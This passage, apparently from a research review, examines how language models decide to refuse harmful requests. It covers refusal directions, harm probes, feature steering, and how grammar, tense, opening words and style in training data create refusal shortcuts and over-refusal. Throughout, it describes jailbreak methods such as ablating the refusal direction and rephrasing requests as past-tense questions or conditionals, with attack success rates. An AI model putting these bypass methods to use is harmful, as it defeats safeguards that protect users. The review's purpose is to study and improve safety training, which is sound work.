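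Refusals of harmful requests do seem to share a last step that one direction can control, and that direction also works across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English instructions into 13 other languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models much more likely to answer harmful requests in all 14 languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well.

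Refusal was weak in Yoruba. Without any intervention, Gemma-2 9B answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 0.4% in English, while Llama-3.1 8B answered 83% in Yoruba and 2% in English. Removing the English refusal direction raised Gemma's rate in Yoruba to 87%, so the direction had been producing some refusals there too. The problem seems to be a weaker signal to trigger refusal, because outside English the activations for harmful and harmless requests often lie closer together. An unfamiliar grammatical form could weaken the signal in the same way while leaving the refusal mechanism intact.

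### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether harm and refusal are one signal or two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The test requires cases where one is present without the other, so the study used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. It compared the activations for these requests at the last token of the request and at the last template marker.

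Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template markers after the request are missing, so they compared models' internal states at the last token of the request and at the last template marker. At the last token of the request, the states for harmful requests that a model had answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the last template marker they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had also answered. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to hold a signal about harm, and the second a signal about whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

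Zhao and colleagues computed a second direction, which they call the harmfulness direction, from a difference of means at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers can't tell from refusals alone that the two do different things.

Zhao and colleagues designed a test to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. They gave the model a request, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

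The result for the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In an online exchange about the test, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by making such words more likely. Their example of a dangerous request is better evidence. The model correctly answered "Certainly" when asked whether the request was dangerous, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A stronger harm signal should have the opposite effect.

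A larger retest supports the separation. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared 15 open models on requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that measures only how harmful a request is should rank these requests the same way in both models, so it can't match both models' behaviour. The statistic they built on this idea is 0 for a score all models share and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

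Scores read at the end of the request came out at 0.04, and scores read at the last template marker came out at 0.23. The scores from the end of the request are therefore nearly independent of what the particular model does next. The test can't exclude a tendency to refuse that all the models share, but it rules out the view that harm and refusal are the same signal everywhere.

Because the harm and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could suppress refusal and leave the harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues found some that seem to work this way. Others weaken the harm signal too. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 kinds of jailbreak, mainly on four open models that are easy to jailbreak. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models, although a larger drop did not clearly mean a more effective jailbreak. *HARC*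 (2026) also reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins.

Most of these jailbreaks add role-play, strings of nonsense or instructions not to refuse, which alters a request far more than a change in grammar would. A separate test is needed to show whether the harm signal remains when a command is only reworded as a question.

### The harm signal in eight grammatical forms

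Klerings and colleagues tested this with a centroid probe, a simple classifier that compares a request's activations with the average for each class. For each layer l, they average the activations over all the tokens of the request to get h_l, and compute

s_l = cos(h_l, μ_harmful) − cos(h_l, μ_harmless)

where cos is cosine similarity and each μ is the mean over the training requests in that class. They then average s_l over the layers. If the result is zero or more, the probe classifies the request as harmful.

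They computed the two means from 70% of the commands and tested the probe on the remaining 30% of requests, in all eight forms. Accuracy was around 70% in every form, including the commands, while the attack success rate varied widely. They conclude that models represent harm equally well regardless of grammar, so the failure must occur in a later step.

The probe's accuracy of about 70% is stable but not high, since guessing would give 50%. The accuracy is limited partly because the benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. But Gemma-2 2B's refusals are more accurate than the probe on the same benchmark. If each refusal counts as a judgment of "harmful", the model correctly classifies 87.5% of the commands and 84% of the conditionals. The comparison is rough, because the probe's 70% is an approximate figure for several models. Still, it suggests that models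 use information about harm that the probe misses, and the probe can't show whether that information is equally stable.

Accuracy can also stay nearly level while the kind of error changes. In the same figures, the accuracy of Gemma's refusals falls by only 3.5 points between commands and conditionals, but the number of harmful requests it fails to refuse rises from 0 to 24. Accuracy changes little because Gemma also refuses fewer harmless requests. Similarly, the probe's harm score could fall for every conditional without much effect on the probe's accuracy. Ruling this out would require knowing the probe's misses and false alarms separately for each form.

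The probe may also be responding mostly to vocabulary. Its input is an average over all the tokens, and the eight versions of a request share most of their content words. "Lentil" and "soup" appear in every version of the soup request, whatever its grammar. A classifier that only counted words might be just as stable.

Mishra and colleagues made this kind of comparison using a score that is almost identical to the probe's but uses only the last token of the request. They tested it on 2,248 rewordings that made harmful requests look milder or harmless ones look alarming. With 2,000 training examples per class, a random harmful request got a higher harm score than a random harmless one 65% of the time. The figure for a classifier based on word frequencies was 75%. The original version of the harm score, which used far fewer examples, caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models themselves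 refused 32% with the same number of false alarms.

These results are compatible with Klerings and colleagues on grammar. Persuasive framing and jailbreak wrappers caused most of the damage, while surface changes, including turning requests into questions, had a small effect that nearly vanished with more training examples. But the results do cast doubt on the idea that the model fully recognises the harm and answers anyway.

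Klerings and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's representation of harm. The defence worked on harmful commands, but the model mostly gave an ordinary refusal to harmful requests in other grammatical forms, which suggests it may process them differently. The probe result makes it unlikely that a change of grammar hides the harm from the model completely, but whether it weakens the harm signal is still unknown.

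### Strengthening and weakening an "imperative" feature

The main causal experiment in *Mood Matters* asks what else feeds into refusal. Klerings and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2 2B because the model is small and other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders for it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

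x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. For any given input, most f values are zero. The dictionary entries are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a type of phrase. A language model had written a short label for each feature.

The next step was to find features that influence refusal. The strength of the refusal signal, R, is how far the activation at the last token of the prompt extends along the refusal direction at layer 15. For each feature in layers 1 to 5, the researchers computed

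g_i = d_i · ∇R

where ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to the activations at that earlier layer. A large positive g_i means that strengthening feature i slightly would raise the refusal signal. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had introduced this method. On a prompt about hugging, it picked out a feature for sexual content as the main influence on refusal.

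The gradient is most useful near the point where the model switches between answering and refusing, because a small push changes little if the model already refuses firmly. Klerings and colleagues therefore computed the gradient on harmful conditionals that the model had answered, and averaged the results.

They then used separate collections of ordinary sentences to filter the features for sensitivity to grammar, discarding any feature with the same average strength in commands and conditionals. Of the features that were stronger in commands, they kept the 50 with the highest g_i in each layer. This filter is fairly loose because any difference above zero was enough. The commands also came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions, while the conditionals came from another collection, so some features may have passed because they responded to genre rather than grammar. The researchers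 then read the labels and picked features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

The feature the researchers discuss most is in layer 5, and its label describes imperative verbs and expressions related to commands. They added its direction to the activations at every token of the prompt. Without steering, the model had answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. With the feature strengthened, it refused all 97. Three randomly chosen features, added with the same scaling, produced refusals for 18% of those requests on average.

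The difference is large, but the random features are a weak control. Klerings and colleagues selected the imperative feature because strengthening it raises the refusal signal, and they tuned the amount of steering to maximize that signal. They did not select the random features for any property. The comparison rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. A stricter control would use features that raise the refusal signal as much but have no connection to grammar. If those also gave 100%, the result would be little evidence about the role of grammar in particular.

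It is also uncertain that the feature represents grammatical mood. Klerings and colleagues treat the machine-written labels as rough summaries and rely more on what the features do. Six other features turned more than 90% of the answered harmful requests into refusals, and the labels of two of them mention phrases beginning with "how to", which are typical of questions and titles, not commands. The features all seem to relate to someone wanting or giving instructions. A conditional makes the wish for instructions less explicit, so the model may be responding partly to what the user appears to want. That is a more sensible basis for refusal than verb forms, but still a poor one if the answer would be equally dangerous either way.

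Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse harmless requests. It refused between 49% and 66% of the harmless partners in non-command forms that it had previously answered, depending on the form. However, phrasing a request as a command isn't enough to cause a refusal, since models almost never refuse everyday requests phrased that way.

Weakening the feature had a much smaller effect. It stopped 23 of the model's 100 refusals of harmful commands, and only eight of the new answers were harmful. The other 15 gave no dangerous information. For example, the model answered a request for a hateful blog post with a piece about what the world would lose.

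Redundancy may be part of the reason. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026) studied refusal in the same small Gemma model and in Llama-3.1 8B, and found redundant features that stay dormant until others are suppressed. The simpler explanation is that the requests were still harmful, which was often enough for a refusal.

Klerings and colleagues repeated the experiment on two somewhat larger models from 2024. In Qwen-2.5 7B, strengthening a feature labelled "instructions" turned 97% of answered harmful requests into refusals, and weakening it turned 23% of refusals into answers. The figures were 98% and 3% for a "getting guidance or instructions" feature in Llama-3.1 8B. Strengthening these features also made Qwen refuse 58%, and Llama 44%, of the harmless requests they had answered before.

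The replications show the same imbalance, with refusals easy to produce and hard to remove, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one small model. But both labels are about instructions in general, which again suggests that something broader than the imperative is involved.

### A score with a threshold

A toy example with invented numbers helps explain how one cause can produce both missed refusals and over-refusals. Suppose a model gives each request points for harm, adds four points if the request is a command, and refuses if the total is ten or more.

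| Request | Points for harm | Total as a command | Total as a conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful | 12 | 16: refuses | 12: refuses |
| Moderately harmful | 9 | 13: refuses | 9: answers |
| Harmless but alarming | 7 | 11: refuses | 7: answers |
| Everyday | 1 | 5: answers | 1: answers |

This model makes two mistakes. It answers the moderately harmful request when it is phrased as a conditional, and it refuses the alarming but harmless one when it is phrased as a command. Moving the threshold can't fix both, because the model would refuse the harmful conditional only if the threshold were 9 or lower, and would answer the harmless command only if it were above 11. The two requests differ by four points for form but only two for harm. The better solution is to give less weight to form or to set the harm scores further apart.

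The toy model also behaves much like Gemma-2 2B under steering. Adding four points to every conditional, which corresponds to strengthening the imperative feature, makes the toy model refuse the two harmful requests and the alarming one, but not the everyday one. Subtracting four points from every command makes it stop refusing the moderately harmful request, though it still refuses the severely harmful one.

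A fixed bonus for form explains the results for tense less well. It should move refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction, but they moved slightly in opposite directions when the questions put to Gemma changed from present to past tense. This may be chance, or the past tense may lower the harm score itself.

Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a "soft AND-gate", in which harm and imperative form combine to produce a refusal. They go further in their conclusion, suggesting that syntax is "necessary but not sufficient". Imperative form is not sufficient, since models readily answer everyday commands, but calling it necessary is too strong. In single answers, Gemma-2 2B refused between 76 and 98 of 100 harmful requests in each of the seven non-imperative forms, or 86% overall.

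Grammatical form affects how likely the model is to refuse, especially for requests near the threshold, but refusal doesn't depend entirely on it. When Klerings and colleagues pushed the internal imperative feature strongly in the negative direction, 77 of the 100 refusals remained. This is evidence against the claim that refusal requires the feature, even if the feature is partly active in questions and statements too. The paper's abstract more accurately describes refusal as "partially conditioned" on syntax.

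### Attention heads tied to tense

The features in *Mood Matters* concern commands and instructions and do not explain why models refuse past-tense requests less often than present-tense ones. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the parts of a model responsible for this difference. They used four open models from 2024 and reworded the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors as questions in the present and past tense.

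Park and colleagues then compared requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. For each group, they traced which components contributed most to the difference in how the model processed the two tenses. The same MLPs appeared in both groups, but a few attention heads appeared only in the group where the model answered the past-tense version.

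Setting the output of these heads to zero lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points, while doing the same to random heads lowered it by only one or two. The heads therefore contribute to the failure, but most of it remains without them. In Llama-3.1 8B, where the effect was largest, the ASR fell from 42% to 29%.

Park and colleagues also used the heads to repair the models. They learned how much to scale each head's output to make the model refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned the model on refusals with that scaling in place, then removed the scaling. The table gives the results in per cent. Over-refusal is the share of requests the model refuses in OR-Bench Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

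| Model | ASR before | ASR with heads off | ASR after repair | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42 | 29 | 8 | 28.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 51 | 41 | 8 | 12.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 | 34 | 19 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28 | 22 | 9 | 43.5 | 69.2 |

The repair greatly lowered the attack success rate in every model, but it also more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and raised it fivefold in Qwen. Park and colleagues say their method minimises over-refusal, which is fair only by comparison with harsher methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture with 30% refusals cut the attack success rate to 0–8% but raised over-refusal to 80–99%.

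In Llama, the repair also worked against jailbreaks that don't involve tense. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for computer-generated nonsense strings and from 30% to 13% for another method, LogiBreak. These drops and the rise in over-refusal suggest that much of the improvement came from making the models more likely to refuse in general. In the toy model, this would correspond to lowering the threshold.

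## How training data ties refusal to familiar phrasing

If the grammar of a request affects whether a model refuses it, the usual explanation is shortcut learning. A harmless surface feature happens to appear alongside refusals in the training data, and the model learns to respond to that feature instead of, or as well as, the harm.

### How a shortcut forms

Shortcuts were a problem in language processing long before chat models. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, mention a dataset in which models had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another. The words "cat" and "sleeping" tended to appear in contradictions, so a model could do well on those pairs without comparing the sentences. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, distinguish the core features of a request, which carry its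 meaning, from spurious ones, such as an opening word that the user could easily replace.

Refusal training is prone to shortcuts because several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the data contain harmful commands paired with refusals and harmless commands paired with answers, but no harmful questions. The harmless commands rule out "refuse every command," but "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful commands" both fit every example, so the training loss doesn't favor the broader rule. The narrower rule resembles what Klerings and colleagues found in Gemma-2 2B, where an "imperative" feature and a harm signal together influence refusal.

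### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues examined the published post-training data of three open model families to see whether real data are this lopsided. They took the last sentence of each English prompt and used a parser to classify it as a command or a question. The table shows the percentage of commands.

| Model family | SFT | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
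|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| Apertus | 59 | 81 | – |
| Tulu-3 | 73 | 82 | 60 |

Nearly all the prompts (96% to 97%) were in the active voice. The parser almost perfectly distinguished commands from questions on 200 test prompts, but those prompts were tidy single sentences, and real prompts are often messier.

These counts cover all prompts, most of them harmless. In the safety examples alone, the split between commands and questions is more even for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3. This counts against the shortcut explanation, because a model that has seen plenty of refused questions has little reason to learn to refuse only harmful commands. Klerings and colleagues argue that the bias towards commands in the rest of the data is too strong for the safety examples to offset. They treat the counts as a first indication and rely on a training experiment for the causal claim.

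Their reply has a weakness. The rest of the data consists mostly of harmless commands with helpful answers, which should teach a model to obey commands. Safety examples make up about 5% of Olmo-3's SFT data. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them are commands and that all of them call for a refusal. With 87% commands overall, the data would give

P(refuse | command) = 0.025 / 0.87 ≈ 3%

P(refuse | question) = 0.025 / 0.13 ≈ 19%

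A model that relied only on these frequencies would refuse questions more readily than commands, which is the opposite of the bias in the tests.

Counting more types of phrasing might resolve this. The parser had only two categories, so it would presumably count a conditional such as "If someone wanted to make lentil soup, how would they do it?" as an ordinary question. The safety examples could contain many plain questions and hardly any conditionals, which were the worst form for all 16 models. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count conditionals or noun phrases.

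The overall share of commands is also a poor predictor of which models have the largest gap. Apertus has the lowest share in SFT, yet Apertus 8B had the widest gap of the 16 models. Tulu-3 70B, whose safety examples are more balanced, had the narrowest. A comparison of two models of such different sizes is not conclusive, but it suggests that the phrasing of the safety examples matters more than the phrasing of the other training examples.

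### Retraining with mixed phrasing

In both Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the gap between forms already existed after SFT. The later stages narrowed it for some forms and widened it for others, so Klerings and colleagues limited their training experiment to SFT. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each on a tenth of Tulu-3's SFT data, starting from the pretrained model so that no earlier refusal training could interfere. They cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% because SFT without a preference stage tends to cause more over-refusal.

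One version had no safety examples, another had only commands, and the last had examples that a larger Llama model had written in a mixture of grammatical forms. The table gives ASR@10 as a percentage.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
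| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Safety examples phrased as commands stopped every harmful command but made almost no difference to conditionals. They also cut the success rate of harmful requests by nearly half for present- and future-tense questions and by about four fifths for statements, compared with the version that had no safety examples. Mixing the phrasing of the safety examples then cut the success rate for conditionals from 85% to 8%. The command-only and mixed versions differed in little besides the phrasing of 1% of their data, so this is good evidence that phrasing can cause refusal bias. Mixing the phrasing did no clear damage to general ability, as scores on four standard tests changed by less than three points.

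The phrasing of safety examples can't explain the whole gap, because the version trained without any still gave harmful answers to 38% of the commands and 90% of the conditionals. This 52-point difference may come from refusals that remain in the ordinary chat data, or the pretrained model may already treat the two forms differently. Training on refused commands widened the gap to 85 points.

Mixed phrasing also raised the success rate for harmful commands from 0% to 23%, the highest rate of any form. Klerings and colleagues give two likely reasons. Spreading the safety examples over several forms left fewer refused commands, and the rest of the data still consisted mostly of commands that the model should obey. Having fewer refused commands can't fully explain the result, because the other forms shared the same small set of safety examples and their success rates were between 7% and 13%.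 The harmless commands probably explain the difference, as the frequency calculation above would predict. If so, developers who vary the phrasing of their safety examples should also vary the phrasing of their harmless ones. Klerings and colleagues think the problem might shrink with more data, since they used only a tenth of the original set.

The experiment has two other limits. The same model wrote the training and test versions from the same list of forms, so the mixed version was tested only on forms it had been trained on. The results also don't include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

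### Past-tense refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo

The 2024 fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo did measure over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and paired each with the same one-line refusal. They added ordinary conversations in varying amounts, then tested each fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests in JBB-Behaviors. Every mixture contained all 394 refusals, so one with 2% refusals had about 19,300 ordinary conversations and one with 30% had about 900.

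The table shows the results as percentages, with 20 past-tense attempts per request. The figures for the original model appear to come from all 100 requests.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | ASR, GPT-4 judge | ASR, Llama-3 judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74 | 47 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 61 |

When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. The 2% mixture is arguably the better compromise. Llama-3 8B had a similar success rate (27%) but refused more of the harmless requests (19%).

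The model learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not in its fine-tuning data, so it had not just memorised the examples. But it may have learned a cruder rule, such as refusing most questions about how people used to do things. All the past-tense requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion added were harmful, and they measured over-refusal on harmless commands. A proper check would include harmless questions about the past, like "How did people make lentil soup?" Refusals of harmless commands also rose, so the new examples affected requests well beyond the past tense.

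Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest why refusal carries over between languages more easily than between tenses. Models tend to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, but they have to represent the past and present tenses differently because tense changes the meaning. They did not test this explanation.

### Opening words in image-and-text models

A question's opening word, like its grammar, can become a shortcut. Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of the questions in VLGuard, a popular safety dataset for vision-language models, which take an image along with text. More than 80% of the safe questions began with "what", and only unsafe questions began with "share".

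Chen and colleagues then tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, after fine-tuning it on this dataset. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the original unsafe requests. When they reworded the requests to begin with "what" and allowed three tries, the figure rose to 55%. Paraphrases that did not begin with "what" were ineffective. Rewording safe requests to begin with "share" raised refusals from 4% to 92% in a single try.

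The second result is more convincing. Before safety fine-tuning, the model refused 0.4% of the safe requests whether or not they began with "share", so the fine-tuning must have created the link. The 55% is harder to interpret because the judge counted any relevant answer to an unsafe request as unsafe, even if it was harmless. The rate for the original model also rose, from 64% to 90%, so some of the increase is unrelated to safety training.

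Chen and colleagues also tried machine unlearning, which removes unsafe knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. One method scrambles the model's internal representation of unsafe material. It kept unsafe answers to 10% after the "what" rewording and refusals to 8% after the "share" rewording. However, the model responded to most unsafe requests with irrelevant text, which helps a user less than a refusal with a reason.

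### Sentence templates

Longer patterns can also become shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined syntactic templates, which are sequences of word types such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same pattern.

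To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 facts, using a separate template for each subject area. The models completed at least 92% of the facts correctly with the usual template, but only 40% to 51% with a template from another area. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when they replaced key words with their opposites, so those words had little effect on the answers. With nonsense sentences, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the Paris example seems unusually extreme.

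Shaib and colleagues then tested whether templates affect refusal. They took 1,000 harmful requests and added text that follows templates from two kinds of exercise in the model's instruction data. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of the unaltered requests, but only 2.5% when they began with a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises. The researchers link this drop to the lack of refusals in that part of the data.

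The full results are much less consistent. Of the 20 combinations tested, 11 lowered the refusal rate and nine raised it. Text from maths exercises raised it in eight of ten cases, even though such exercises presumably contain few refusals too. The added text also gives the model a different task, so the fall to 2.5% may have little to do with sentence structure. The fine-tuning experiment shows that models can learn to rely on templates, but the evidence that this explains refusals is weak.

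### Styles learned from harmless instructions

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with requests for a particular style of answer. "Create a list of healthy snacks", for example, consists of a style pattern, "create a list of", and a topic. They split 2,134 harmful requests this way and gave both the full request and the topic alone to 36 models, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In 32 of the models, the full requests got harmful answers more often than the topics alone.

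This comparison alone is weak evidence about style, because someone who types only "healthy snacks" has not asked for anything in particular, so a model might respond with general remarks. Two other results link the effect more closely to training. For the OLMo models, the style patterns that got more harmful answers were also more common in the instruction data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or poems, its rate of harmful answers rose most for harmful requests in the same style.

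When a grammatical form appears mostly in harmless requests that get answers, the model becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests in that form. This probably made commands riskier in the mixed-phrasing experiment. The same effect should make ordinary chat models comply with harmful commands, but they usually refuse them. Their safety data must contain enough refused commands to counteract the effect, whereas rarer forms such as conditionals may lack this protection.

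Xiao and colleagues' proposed remedy supports this reading. They added 50 safety examples to 10,000 harmless instructions and measured how much the success rate changed for requests in the same style. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model and style | No safety examples | 50 ordinary examples | 50 examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, poems | +39 | +17 | −2 |
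| Qwen2.5 3B, legal documents | +71 | +45 | −6 |

The number of safety examples was the same in both cases, so the matching style made the difference.

### Over-refusal as the same shortcut

The same mechanism can make a model refuse harmless requests, as the word "share" did in LLaVA. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of harmful training requests and keeping the rest. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". They gave the edited requests to a version of Llama-3 8B with most of its safety training removed. The model refused 4% of them before fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary harmless examples, and 71% afterward. The refusal rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to be much less like the originals.

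According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals spread because each training step on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others, by an amount that depends on how similarly the model processes them internally. The paper reports that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes remained especially similar in this respect throughout safety training, and that the model ended up refusing more than 20% of the look-alikes.

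If similarity is the problem, harmless examples that resemble harmful requests should be the most useful. Xue and colleagues found that training with 248 examples of this kind led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than training with about 22,000 general ones. The Llama model trained with the matched examples refused 56% of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, compared with 96% for the one trained with the general examples. However, harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1% to 8%. The general examples were also an unusually poor baseline, since the model trained with them refused 96% of school maths problems.

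The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety answers into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1 8B answered in two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and two sets of harmful requests.

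| Form of the safety answers | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Varied refusal phrase, then reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

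The model trained on stock phrases refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on reasons gave instructions. Surprisingly, a repeated opening that thanked the user did nearly as much damage as one that refused, so a repeated opening seems to be harmful whatever its words are. A model can predict a fixed opening just by recognising that a request looks like the safety examples, and a word like "blow" may be enough for that. Predicting a reason that names the danger requires the model to work out what the danger is.

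Kim and Kim also tested whether the stock phrase can become tied to individual words. They included the phrase only when the request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal", and used reasons alone for all the other safety examples. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The effect was smaller for other words. Compliance with requests about money fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was tied to any of the other words, so only six points of the drop (three of the 50 requests tested per word) are specific to "money".

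### Can balanced data be complete?

These experiments suggest that developers should balance their data, so that harmful and harmless requests appear in the same forms. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can remove every shortcut. They give a toy dataset for judging whether a phrase is positive:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
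| not bad | positive |

When each word in a sentiment dataset appears equally often with positive and negative labels, no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise word pairs, so it can learn that "very good" is always positive and misclassify "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would require labelling "very good" as negative half the time, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all useful signal.

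The argument is correct, but refusal training does not need that much balance. It only needs to bring refusal bias to zero, and words for dangerous things should make refusal more likely. Developers can bring the bias to zero in the data for any form they think of by writing both harmful and harmless requests in that form. The mixed-phrasing experiment did this only for the safety examples.

Listing all the forms is harder. Combining the eight grammatical forms in *Mood Matters* with the eleven tones that Panda and Rai tested and six of Xiao and colleagues' styles would give 528 versions of each request, before counting other languages. Klerings and colleagues consider perfectly balanced data unrealistic for this reason. They present their mixed data as a test of the cause and suggest teaching models about harm earlier in training.

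Developers may not need to train on every combination, though, if refusal generalises from a varied sample. Safety examples phrased as commands gave some protection against harmful questions, and Xiao and colleagues report that their remedy also works for styles missing from the training data. A more direct test would leave one grammatical form out of the mixed safety examples and measure how often the model refuses harmful requests in that form. If the model still answered harmful conditionals after training on the other seven forms, developers would have to keep finding and patching new forms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest also checking the model's answers, since recognising a harmful answer seems easier than anticipating every way to ask for one.

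## Shallow alignment: safety in the first words of the answer

Lopsided training data would explain why the form of a request affects refusal. Qi and colleagues offer the main rival explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, just enough to make it open with a refusal, and they call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, any change to a prompt that keeps the model from opening with a refusal could be enough to bypass the training, whether or not the change is grammatical, because the training has little effect on later tokens.

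Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" differently, to describe alignment in which a model rejects harmful requests without reasoning about the harm. They link this to failures on indirect phrasing. A model could have this fault without its safety depending on the first words of its answer, or the reverse.

### What a refusal phrase does by itself

Chat models begin their refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, the chat version of Gemma 7B opened 97% of its answers with "I am unable", and Llama-2 7B Chat was almost as repetitive. Qi and colleagues tested how much such a phrase reduces harmful answers in models without safety training. They wrote the first few words of each answer for the pretrained versions of both models and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

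| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without any words supplied to start their answers. Starting the pretrained models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made them about as safe as the chat versions, at least on this measure. This makes sense because people who write those words rarely go on to do what they have just refused, and pretrained models learn from a lot of human writing.

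Training could therefore reach a nearly perfect safety score just by making a few opening words more likely. To find out whether real training does this, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions one token at a time.

### Measuring the difference token by token

Their measure is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. At position k in an answer, it is

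KL(k) = Σ π_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

where x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that point, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. If the two models give every token the same probability, the result is zero.

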